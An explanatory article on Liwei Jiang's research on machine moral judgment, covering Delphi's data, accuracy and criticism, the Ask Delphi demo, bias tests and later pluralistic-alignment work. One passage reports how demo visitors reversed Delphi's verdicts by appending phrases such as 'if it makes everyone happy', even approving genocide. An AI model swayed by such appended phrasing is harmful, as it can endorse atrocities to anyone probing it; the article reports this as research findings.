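# Liwei Jiang's research on machine moral judgment, pluralistic alignment and AI safety tools

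## Who is Liwei Jiang, and how did Delphi learn to predict moral judgments?

Liwei Jiang is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems handle human values and how to make those systems safe. Her best-known work is Delphi, a program that takes a short description of an act, such as "ignoring a phone call", and predicts whether people would call it right, wrong or a matter of choice. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the first version in *Delphi* in October 2021, and a public web demo drew millions of queries. After several revisions, they published the final account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

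Jiang studied computer science and mathematics at Colby College in Maine from 2015 to January 2019. From 2017 she also worked with a group at Stanford on chatbots that teach facts and English. She began a PhD at the University of Washington in September 2019. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a health-tracking tool for people with migraine as her first project there. In 2020 she started working with Yejin Choi, who became her adviser, and in June of that year she joined Choi's team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. She stayed at Ai2 as a student researcher until December 2024. She joined the chipmaker NVIDIA as an intern in March 2025 and became a research scientist there in April 2026. In May 2026 she announced that she had defended her PhD.

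Jiang divides her work into three lines in *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*, her research statement for academic job applications. The first is modelling human morality and values, including values on which people differ. The second is building safeguards for AI systems already in use, and the third is looking for ways humans and AI can improve each other. Delphi belongs to the first line and predates nearly everything else in the programme. Jiang led its design, compiled its training data and developed its later hybrid version, and Choi supervised the project.

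### What Delphi predicts

Delphi is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It is part of the wider field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

Moral philosophers distinguish descriptive claims, which are about what people judge to be right, from normative claims, which are about what is right. "Most people think it rude to mow the lawn at midnight" is a descriptive claim that a survey could settle. A survey couldn't settle the normative claim that you ought not to do it. Jiang and her co-authors present Delphi as a descriptive model that predicts what certain people would say. But its answers are phrased as normative claims, such as "it's rude", with no mention of whose opinion that is.

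### From advice columns to training data

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Jiang merged existing datasets and converted them into one question-and-answer format, without commissioning new judgments. *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) gives the full breakdown.

The largest source by far is a dataset named Social Chemistry. Its makers scraped 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums (one where people ask whether they behaved badly, one for confessions), the advice column Dear Abby and a corpus of short stories. They then paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, to write "rules of thumb" about them. Each rule joins a judgment ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am"). The judgments Delphi learned from this dataset were therefore those of the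 crowdworkers, not of Reddit users.

Three smaller datasets fill gaps:

- ETHICS contributes short scenarios by crowdworkers. Its makers deliberately left out divisive questions such as capital punishment.
- Moral Stories contributes little narratives in which a character can reach the same goal by a moral or an immoral route.
- Social Bias Frames contributes online posts with labels for offensiveness. Jiang's team added it so that Delphi would learn to reject prejudiced remarks.

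Templates then generated multiple training items from this material. For example, the rule that it is okay to change plans if there's a good reason produced four items: the action alone, the question "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?", and two more that included the original situation, in which someone was annoyed by a sudden change of plans. A separate script reversed the judgments in the rules, so that Delphi was trained on both a statement to accept and its opposite to reject. The 1.7 million figure therefore counts training items, not separate acts of judgment. About 87% of Norm Bank comes from one dataset, Social Chemistry, which contains 292,000 rules of thumb.

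### Training, and the bear

Delphi's training had three stages. Google first built T5-11B, a general language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Researchers then trained T5-11B further on six tests of common sense and called the result Unicorn. Finally, Jiang's team trained Unicorn on Norm Bank for about 72 hours. They chose Unicorn because moral judgments often depend on plain facts about the world. For example, a person has to know what live sockets do to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch one with a coin. The common-sense training turned out to matter little. A version trained directly from T5-11B scored 93.3% on one of the main measures, compared with 93.5% for Delphi.

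Delphi works in two modes. In yes/no mode, it takes a statement that contains a moral judgment, for example that women cannot be scientists, and returns a label (agree or disagree) with a short phrase such as "no, women can". In free-form mode, it takes a situation or a question about one and returns a label (good, bad or discretionary) with a few words that make the judgment more specific, such as "it's rude", "it's dangerous" or "you shouldn't". The first version also compared pairs of situations, but the researchers later set this use aside.

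The team's favourite example is about killing a bear. Delphi's output is "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". The last two inputs differ by one word, so a program that reacted only to "killing" or only to "child" would get one of them wrong. Variety in the training data seems to have helped Delphi handle such differences. In one experiment, the team trained one smaller model only on simple acts like "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts with context, like "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the mixture was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), although its training set was one-seventh the size.

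### Why examples and not rules

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues chose on practical grounds to have the system learn from examples rather than take the more obvious approach of applying written moral principles. Even a simple principle like "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions, such as self-defence and killing mosquitoes, and a machine could not work out from a short list of axioms that interrupting a meeting is rude. Principles can also conflict, as when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings. The norm against lying then conflicts with the norm against hurting people, and neither determines which should take priority. Early AI researchers had tried to write intelligence down as logical rules, but their systems failed on ordinary inputs. Systems that learned from large numbers of examples had worked much better.

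The researchers also had an ethical reason. Someone has to choose the principles, and they did not think computer scientists should. In 2021 they denied that any universal set of moral precepts could serve as the basis. Jiang and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2025 that starting from many people's views on simple cases reduces the influence of the researchers' own values but does not remove it. That caution is justified, because leaving out capital punishment and adding a dataset against prejudice were both choices about values. The choice of judges matters at least as much, since the people who supplied Norm Bank's judgments were mostly educated white Americans.

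The Delphi team drew on a 1951 article by the American political philosopher John Rawls, which proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". Rawls suggested collecting many people's judgments on many moral cases and looking for shared patterns. A careful theorist could then state those patterns as general principles and extend them to new cases. Rawls meant this as a thought experiment, and the Delphi team saw crowdsourcing and machine learning as a way to carry it out. Delphi fits the first half of the procedure well, but it extends the patterns to new cases without anyone having stated them as principles. Because the patterns are stored in the model's 11 billion parameters, nobody can read them off and argue with them.

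By 1971, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had concluded that collecting judgments is not enough, since a whole population can share a prejudice. He argued that we should sometimes revise a principle to fit a firm judgment about a case, and sometimes revise a common judgment to fit a principle of justice, until the two agree. He called this state reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept this view and describe Delphi as only the bottom-up half of the process, which works from judgments about cases.

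### How accurate was it?

Delphi's answers on unseen Norm Bank items matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model when the project began, scored 60.2%, and GPT-4 scored 79.5%.

"Accurate" here means "in agreement with crowdworkers". For Delphi's 92.8%, the team drew 1,000 items at random and showed the model's wording to three evaluators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The majority decided whether the judgment was plausible. GPT-3's 60.2% comes from a different measurement. The team gave GPT-3 no examples, worked out which label it found most probable, and checked by program whether that label matched Norm Bank. The detailed scores that Jiang and colleagues report allow a comparison like for like, averaged here over the two modes:

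| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the wording plausible | 92.8% | 82.8% | not reported |
| Two-way label matches Norm Bank | 95.8% | 75.6% | 60.2% |

Delphi's lead is even wider on labels alone than in the mixed comparison. But GPT-3 did much better when given 30 examples, and Delphi then led it by ten points in plausible wording. The two-way label is also a lenient measure, because in free-form mode it merges "good" with "discretionary". Delphi scored 80.4% when the three labels were kept separate.

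GPT-4's 79.5% also came without examples. Delphi had trained on about 1.4 million items in the same format as the test, so part of the 13-point gap probably reflects familiarity with Norm Bank's conventions rather than a better grasp of what people think. The first version of the paper reports 92.1% for Delphi and 52.3% for GPT-3 without examples, but those figures come from an earlier evaluation and aren't comparable with the later ones.

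For a second test, the researchers went beyond Norm Bank and wrote 259 situations by starting with simple acts and changing their context step by step. For example, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7% of these right. The researchers report a 16.1-point lead over GPT-3, based on its score when given 30 examples (72.6%). GPT-3 did slightly better with only three examples (75.4%), which reduces the lead to 13.3 points. Whenever added context changed people's judgment, Delphi's judgment moved in the same direction, though it matched the size of the shift in only 74.5% of cases. This is better evidence of flexibility than the Norm Bank score, but the set is small and Delphi's own makers wrote it.

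The training also helped with other tasks. After training on a further 100 examples of indirect hate speech, Delphi classified new messages correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.1% for T5-11B trained on the same examples. In another experiment, the team used Delphi to choose among candidate sentences while a second model wrote short stories. Human raters found that the resulting stories showed more care and fairness, and that the language was no worse.

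### The hybrid: "mass genocide for greater good"

Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make. Visitors to the demo found many of them, including offensive ones. For example, Delphi labelled "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, apparently because "for greater good" offset "mass genocide".

Jiang's remedy was Delphi-Hybrid, the project's attempt at the top-down half of Rawls's approach. It adds a layer of explicit reasoning to Delphi and handles the phrase as follows.

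1. It breaks the phrase into its parts, "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". GPT-3 supplies paraphrases of the whole, such as "mass genocide in the name of the greater good".
2. Delphi judges each piece separately. Mass genocide comes out negative, achieving a greater good positive, and both paraphrases negative.
3. Hand-written rules add further judgments. They implement ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, among them "do not kill". To find out which principles apply, another model lists likely motives and consequences of the act, and the system counts morally loaded words in that list. Here the rules all give negative judgments.
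4. All these judgments become points in a graph. The system draws a line between two points wherever they clash logically. A phrase and its paraphrase, for example, should not get different labels.
5. A search finds the most consistent set of judgments to keep, and a majority vote within that set decides the answer. For this phrase the answer is negative.

The search in the last step is a maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, which computer scientists have standard tools for solving. Each judgment has a weight: 3 if it is Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase or a paraphrase, 1 if it concerns a part or comes from a rule. The system maximises the total weight of the judgments it keeps plus the number of clashes it resolves by dropping one side or both. Dropping a judgment therefore raises this sum when the number of remaining judgments it clashes with is greater than its weight. Delphi's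 "neutral" has a weight of 3, so four clashes are enough for the system to drop it.

The hybrid raised accuracy by 3.7 points on a set of morally charged demo queries that were hard for Delphi, but lowered it by 2.0 points on ordinary Norm Bank items. Jiang and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because a reader can inspect the graph and see where each judgment came from. That is a real advantage over a bare label, but 3.7 points is a modest improvement on Delphi's errors for such a complex system.

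The hybrid also falls some way short of reflective equilibrium, in which Rawls wanted principles and judgments to correct each other and stay corrected. A clash in the hybrid removes a judgment from the graph for that query only, and leaves Gert's rules and Delphi's parameters unchanged. The authors say that they chose Gert's theory to show that such a combination is feasible, and that they do not endorse it. That is reasonable, but it leaves open who should choose the rules, the question that learning from examples was meant to avoid.

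### Moral judgment in current models

The comparisons with GPT-3 and GPT-4, now dated, supported the claim that language models need explicit moral teaching, but later work has weakened that claim. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four open models label 2,024 yes/no items from Norm Bank with no human answers to learn from. Their method searches for the labels that best predict one another without contradiction. All four models reached at least 81% accuracy, matching or beating the same models trained on human labels. That is well below Delphi's 98% label accuracy in yes/no mode, but it suggests that much of what Norm Bank teaches is already present in ordinary text. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations and finds that larger models fit human preferences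 better in dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Criticism has shifted from the moral verdicts models give to the stability of those verdicts and the reasons behind them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' preferences in the self-driving dilemmas are more extreme than people's and vary with the language of the prompt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assign blame differently when the same story is told from another point of view or the prompt format changes, mostly in borderline cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared reasons as well as labels on 500 items and found that models often agree with the human majority but give different moral reasons.

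Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the points on philosophers' own lists. But much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2%, so listing considerations may be easier than answering the dilemmas. In open-ended answers to the same dilemmas, the leading models scored about 70% and the small ones between 53% and 59%.

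## Why did the Ask Delphi demo cause a controversy, and were the critics right?

Ai2 put Delphi online on 14 October 2021 as "Ask Delphi", a web page where anyone could type in a situation, click "Ponder" and read a verdict. Visitors soon drew racist and homophobic answers from it, and researchers began to argue about whether anyone should build such a program. The argument mixed three questions: whether the team released the demo responsibly, whether Delphi was a good model, and whether predicting moral verdicts is a sensible task. The critics were mostly right about the release. They were only partly right about the model and the task, but more so than the team first admitted.

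### What visitors found

The demo received 3 million different queries in a few weeks, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, and Jiang and colleagues put the total at over four million by July 2022. Each answer had a link for sharing it on Twitter. Most of the attention went to Delphi's mistakes, and The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) collected some of the worst. Delphi labelled a white supremacist slogan "good". In the mode that compared two situations, it ranked being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reported that Delphi answered "It's okay" to "a white man walking towards you at night", while its answer to the same phrase about a black man was clearly racist.

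Visitors also learned to reverse verdicts by adding a phrase. "If it makes everyone happy" could turn condemnation into approval, even for genocide, while "without apologizing" made "making pancakes" rude. Jiang and colleagues also found that practising drums was "okay" at 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm, and that torturing a cat became "okay" if others didn't see it.

The team removed the comparison mode and added filters. Within days it also put a disclaimer on the site, and soon afterwards it added terms with three boxes that visitors had to tick. By version 1.0.4 some of the strangest verdicts were gone, including one that it is immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed your children.

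### Was it responsible to release the demo?

Jiang responded that people had misunderstood the project. "Delphi is not built to give people advice," she told Futurism. She described it as a research prototype for studying how AI systems could learn social norms, and said the team wanted the beta version to show how far machines lag behind people in moral reasoning. Choi more bluntly told GeekWire that it was "an irrational response" to see Delphi as a new moral authority, since nobody thinks that a child who learns right from wrong becomes one.

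This is a fair statement of what the team intended, but the demo invited the misunderstanding. The team had named it after an oracle, and it gave short, confident answers even to questions on which people disagree. Metz (2021) reported in *Can a machine learn morality?* that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether it was right to kill one person to save 100 others, and it answered that he should. GeekWire's reporter asked whether universal healthcare should be a basic human right and got "It should." Jiang herself, in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, described Delphi as able to reason well about "complicated everyday situations", which is hard to reconcile with a demo meant to expose the limits of machines.

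Disclaimers could not prevent every misunderstanding. The philosopher Brett Karlan told Futurism that people who knew little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and assume the statement had moral authority. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Karlan and Colin Allen argued that the team should have anticipated the trouble, because Microsoft had already had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within 24 hours over racist and sexist tweets. The researchers admitted mistakes in a blog post and said they had not expected people to try so hard to expose Delphi's limits. Ai2 began changing how it reviews public demos.

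The release did have scientific value. GeekWire reported that Delphi's accuracy fell from 92.1% in the laboratory to a little over 80% on real queries, and that the team later used visitors' queries to retrain the model and to test the hybrid version. But the demo didn't need an oracle's name or a share button to provide these benefits. If each answer had begun "most US crowdworkers would probably say", the demo could have collected many of the same failures with less risk of misleading anyone.

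### How biased was the model?

Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to measure Delphi's bias. They wrote 38 templates, such as "{identity} have the right to equal pay", and filled in each one with 213 identities, from "women" to "people from North Korea". This produced 8,094 statements. They assumed everyone has every right in the declaration, so they counted any disagreement from Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105.

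They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on Norm Bank plus 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about gender, race or other social identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it wrong. Delphi+ failed on 0.7% of the statements, with no loss of accuracy on Norm Bank. The failure rates varied by group:

| Identities in the statement | Delphi | Delphi+ |
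|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 0% | 0% |

The retraining helped most on statements about groups such as poor and homeless people, where Delphi had done worst. But failures for religion rose slightly.

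The 1.3% figure is a poor measure of Delphi's bias and could overstate or understate it. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about how the world is, and in some places that claim is false. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", failures fell to 0.2%, so many of the original failures may reflect unjust facts rather than prejudiced judgment. On the other hand, the test covers only formal statements of rights. It found no failures for sexual orientation, although the demo had ranked being straight above being gay. A person can agree that black men have a right to equal pay and still think worse of one who walks towards them at night, and the test would not detect that kind of prejudice in a model.

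Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It correctly labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but wrongly labelled it "okay" in Qatar. It also labelled eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. In a follow-up study that Jiang and colleagues cite, Fraser and colleagues (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires. Its answers tended to match the moral principles of the demographic groups that had labelled its training data. This is expected of a model that predicts its annotators' opinions, and it is a reason not to present those opinions as everyone's.

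### Does the task make sense?

More data and better training could reduce all these faults, but Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that they could not fix the problems with the task itself. An earlier version of the paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), dealt only with Delphi. The 2022 version extends the argument to any program that turns a short text into a moral verdict.

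Talat and colleagues also complained that the 2021 Delphi paper reflected almost only the views of computer scientists and dismissed the application of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic". Allen and Karlan added that it used the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" without mentioning the two decades of machine morality research they came from. For the 2022 revision, the Delphi team brought in Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Canada, as a co-author to guide its use of ethical theory. The revision also cites the earlier research, including a book that Allen co-wrote, and replies to Talat and colleagues by name.

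Talat and colleagues point out that many of Delphi's judgments have little to do with morality. Its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is health advice. It gave the same output, "you shouldn't", for drinking coffee if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant, although one is a religious rule and the other a medical opinion. Jiang and colleagues replied in 2025 that they included both moral norms and social conventions because, according to recent work in moral psychology, no coherent line separates them. That is a good reason to include rules about noisy lawnmowers, but not advice about allergies, which isn't a social convention. Including such advice also makes Delphi's accuracy harder to interpret, because a correct safety tip counts as much as a correct judgment about cruelty.

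Talat and colleagues also doubt that a snippet of text can represent a situation. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing. Text can also be ambiguous. In one of the 2021 paper's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" was more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger", but the first phrase could mean that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim had it. Jiang and colleagues concede much of this. They report that Delphi labelled telling someone to "break a leg" as rude, and they leave longer situations and visual input to future work.

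The central objection is that Delphi is normative, whatever its makers intend. Talat and colleagues accept that researchers can describe a population's moral views, as surveys do, but argue that an output such as "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act. Some of the wording in the 2021 paper supported this objection. Jiang and colleagues began the abstract by asking what it would take "to teach a machine to behave ethically", and wrote that they wanted to assess whether models could "make moral decisions". In its December newsletter, AI2 (2021) still described Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes".

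In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981. The social scientists who run it report the most common answers by country or region but do not endorse them. Predicting moral judgments can therefore be a descriptive task, and Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that any model of this kind must be normative. But the comparison doesn't show that the demo was descriptive. Survey researchers report whom they asked and how many people gave each answer, while Delphi's output was just "it's wrong", so a unanimous judgment looked the same as a 55–45 split. The team seems to have accepted part of the criticism, because it changed "make moral decisions" to "predict moral judgments" in the 2022 revision.

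The survey comparison also doesn't cover using Delphi inside other AI systems, which the team recommends. When Delphi picks the most acceptable sentence for a story that another system is writing, crowdworkers' approval becomes the standard for the text. Jiang and colleagues say they do not endorse using Delphi to prescribe human decisions, but this use prescribes a machine's decisions.

Talat and colleagues argue that an average of moral opinions may just preserve the prejudices of the time, such as past justifications of slavery or present hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They contrast this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. That worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, and they argue that moral questions have no such answer. Societies revise their moral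 views through debate, and a model that only outputs verdicts leaves no room for it.

Jiang and colleagues agree that crowds can share prejudices. But they suggest that if there are objective moral truths, averaging many people's judgments might lead towards them, just as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. Averaging only cancels out errors that point in different directions, so it doesn't help in the cases that worry Talat and colleagues, where most people share the same error.

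The team has a better answer to the critics' claim that learning one moral framework from conflicting judgments amounts to wanting a self-contradictory model. Reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgments, and scientists often start from conflicting data. So disagreement in the training data is no objection in principle, although Delphi does not resolve conflicts as those methods do. Jiang and colleagues added in 2025 that researchers in law, anthropology and psychology have found important similarities between people's moral systems. A model could usefully predict that common ground, but it would have to separate it from matters on which people disagree, a problem Jiang took up in later work.

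Talat and colleagues fear that if a company built a model like Delphi into a larger system, nobody would take responsibility for its decisions and users would have little chance to contest them. The crowdworkers made the original judgments, but they don't control the new ones that Delphi derives from them, and a model cannot take responsibility. Jiang and colleagues respond that people should decide whether and how to use Delphi's predictions, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. They have also published the code, the models and Norm Bank, which helps researchers find errors, but someone harmed by a decision still wouldn't know where to complain. The law could settle that by holding whoever deploys the system responsible, so this objection counts more against careless use of Delphi than against building it.

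Talat and colleagues call models like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy", after *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. They are right that better accuracy would not solve the problem, since a perfectly accurate Delphi would reproduce the crowdworkers' prejudices. They want AI developers to build in specific protections that, like seat belts, work without any understanding of ethics, while people continue to make the moral decisions.

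Jiang and colleagues argue that AI systems already make morally loaded decisions, such as when they screen résumés, and are too fast, widespread and complex for regulation and human supervision to be enough. They suggest that a model like Delphi could alert a person to step in when it detects something ethically questionable, such as a call for violence. This is a good reply to the seat-belt argument. A seat belt guards against one known danger, whereas people can ask a chatbot about anything. Its designers can't list every harmful request in advance, so some part of the system has to assess new cases. But alerting a person is a much more modest job than judging whatever anyone typed, as the demo did, and it leaves the decision with someone who can disagree.

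## How can AI serve people who disagree about values?

Delphi gave one verdict per situation, whether or not people agreed about it. In later work, Jiang has sought outputs that preserve disagreement, such as a list of the values at stake or a prediction of what one particular person thinks. Her view of morality changed less than the systems she built. Her team had rejected a universal set of moral precepts in the first Delphi paper, and if anything the team later became more hopeful about common ground. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues write that it may be possible to teach AI systems "moral universals", because people's moral systems overlap in important ways. They also want AI systems to be sensitive to differences between societies and to changes in norms over time.

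### Listing values instead of giving a verdict

*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) replaced the verdict with a list of considerations. Taylor Sorensen of the University of Washington led the project, and Jiang was the second author. The team started from value pluralism, the view that several values can be correct and still conflict, with no higher value to settle the conflict. This differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another.

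One of their examples is playing down your achievements in a competition to let a friend shine. For a situation like this, their model Kaleido lists values (goods people pursue, such as friendship), rights (claims people have on others) and duties (what people owe to others). It then scores each item for relevance (how much it matters here) and valence (whether it supports or opposes the act). Friendship would probably support playing down your achievements, while honesty would probably oppose it.

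The team filtered 1.3 million queries from visitors to Ask Delphi down to 31,000 situations for the training data, and GPT-4 wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties for them, with explanations. Crowdworkers checked a tenth of this material, and all three checkers approved 91% of the items. The team also recruited 613 annotators from varied social groups and found no significant differences between groups in how much they agreed with the lists. But all the annotators lived in the United States, so the study couldn't show whether people elsewhere would agree.

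To produce a list, Kaleido generates 100 candidates, then drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. Crowdworkers compared its lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. They preferred the lists from Kaleido's main version, with 3 billion parameters, 55.5% of the time and those from its largest version 58.3% of the time. Length explains part of this result. Kaleido's lists had about eight items and GPT-4's had seven, and Kaleido's win rate fell to 39.0% when the team shortened its lists to five. But length alone was not enough to win, since the smallest version's lists were as long as the other versions' and won only 32.0% of the time.

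The relevance scores are less convincing, which is a weakness in a system meant to represent many people's values. Kaleido learned them by distinguishing items GPT-4 had written for a situation from items it had written for other situations. The scores therefore mostly reflect what GPT-4 would mention, and their correlation with the share of people who found an item relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31.

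Kaleido can also turn its list into a verdict by multiplying each item's relevance by its valence and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendship has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of +0.8, and honesty has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of −0.7. The total is 0.72 − 0.56 = 0.16, which slightly favours letting the friend shine. A user who doesn't care about friendship here can set its weight to zero, and the total becomes −0.56. (One of Jiang's later safety tools has adjustable weights for harms.) On the Social Chemistry part of Norm Bank, Kaleido's verdicts matched crowdworkers' labels 48.2% of the time and Delphi's matched 78.0%, though Delphi had trained on that data and Kaleido had not. But Kaleido's output was more evenly divided on situations that people find ambiguous or controversial, a signal that Delphi didn't give its users.

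### Three kinds of pluralism

A list of values does not settle how a chatbot should answer a question that divides people. In *Position*, a "roadmap" to pluralistic alignment that Jiang co-authored, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed three approaches. Pluralistic alignment makes room for people's differing values instead of assuming one shared set. Suppose that 60% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, 40% don't, and someone asks a chatbot whether the city should do it.

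- Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot gives every reasonable answer, so it presents the case for the ban and the case against it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- Under steerable pluralism, the chatbot answers from a perspective that the user chooses. It might answer yes from the viewpoint of a cycling club and no from that of a shopkeepers' association.
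- Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot gives each answer as often as the population does. Over 100 separate conversations, it answers yes about 60 times and no about 40 times.

Only the distributional chatbot's answers depend on exactly how the residents split. The Overton answer could be the same if they divided 80 to 20, and the steered answers would not change. A chatbot that always gave the most popular view would answer yes every time.

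Each kind of pluralism has a serious problem. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a large part of the population agrees with it. A widespread prejudice could pass the second test, and this is also the main objection to averaging moral opinions. They allow further restrictions, such as for safety, but then whoever writes the restrictions decides which views count as legitimate.

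Steerable pluralism can turn people into stereotypes. Shopkeepers disagree about cars, and a chatbot that answers "as a shopkeeper" may hide those differences. Distributional pluralism needs a target population, and it is unclear whether that should be the city's residents, its commuters or the whole country. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Someone who asks only once gets one answer picked at random, with no sign that there are others. Distributional pluralism is therefore better suited to simulating surveys, one of the uses the team has in mind, than to giving advice.

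The team also tested whether alignment training narrows the spread of a model's answers. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Language models first learn to predict text, which rewards them for giving each opinion a probability that matches how often people express it. Developers then train them further to give answers that human raters prefer, and nothing in that step preserves the proportions. The researchers compared models' answers with those of survey respondents before and after this further training. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they diverge. The distances from American respondents on questions about global issues were:

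| Model | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distance increased in 23 of 24 comparisons across all the models and surveys. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and the team could not confirm that the "after" model was trained from the "before" model. This is consistent evidence that alignment training narrows answers, at least on multiple-choice questions. But the models matched people's answers poorly even before that training. American and Japanese respondents were only 0.26 apart, and even the best model was further than that from American respondents.

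### Predicting one person's values

One way to avoid stereotyping groups is to model individuals. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang led Sorensen and other colleagues in testing whether language models could do this. They used the World Values Survey, which her team had previously compared to Delphi.

The researchers rewrote the answers of about 93,000 respondents as first-person statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". In the main test, a model read 200 statements from one person and then predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions. The team repeated this for 800 people with three different sets of questions. The ten models they tested scored between about 55% and 65%. The table compares some of them with simpler methods, on a version of the test that merged similar answers:

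| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 200 statements (the best model) | 64.7% |
| Always choosing the most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Copying the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training on survey answers | 74.7% |

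The best untrained model did no better than a method that ignores the person and picks the most common answer worldwide. The small Llama model reached 74.7% after the team trained it on other respondents' answers, so the information needed to do better was available. Copying the answers of similar respondents worked almost as well, but it required data from nearly everyone in the survey, while the Llama model learned each question from 1,600 people.

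Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic facts cannot stand in for a person's values, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-4o did somewhat better with 200 statements than with demographic facts when the test merged similar answers. When the test kept finer distinctions, such as between "very secure" and "quite secure", GPT-4o scored 40.7% with demographic facts and 35.6% with the statements. The lower score may be due more to GPT-4o's trouble with long lists of statements than to anything about people, but it doesn't support the conclusion.

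Accuracy also varied by region. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B predicted South Americans' values worst and those of people from Oceania best. Training on survey answers from around the world narrowed the gap, raising accuracy by 18.2 points for South America and 12.5 points for Oceania. Part of the gap arose because all the respondents from Oceania were New Zealanders, whose answers clustered around the same options and were therefore easier to guess.

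Two models with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much their accuracy varies between groups. The team measured this variation using 13 characteristics, such as income. Llama-3.1-70B and one version of GPT-4o both scored 63.7% overall, but the variation was 1.94 points for Llama and 2.87 for GPT-4o. Better predictions would also bring dangers. The team warns that AI systems closely fitted to people's values could be exploited to manipulate their political views.

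### Do language models all give the same answers?

Pluralism is also hard to achieve if models keep repeating the same few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), another project Jiang led, won a best-paper award at the NeurIPS conference. It measured how similar models' answers are when a question has no single right answer. The team collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots. Because 58% of them involve creative writing, the results mostly concern variety in ideas and wording rather than moral disagreement.

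For the main experiment, the researchers gave 100 of the queries to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per query from each, using settings that encourage variety. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar the answers were. A score of 1 means two answers are practically identical in meaning. The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

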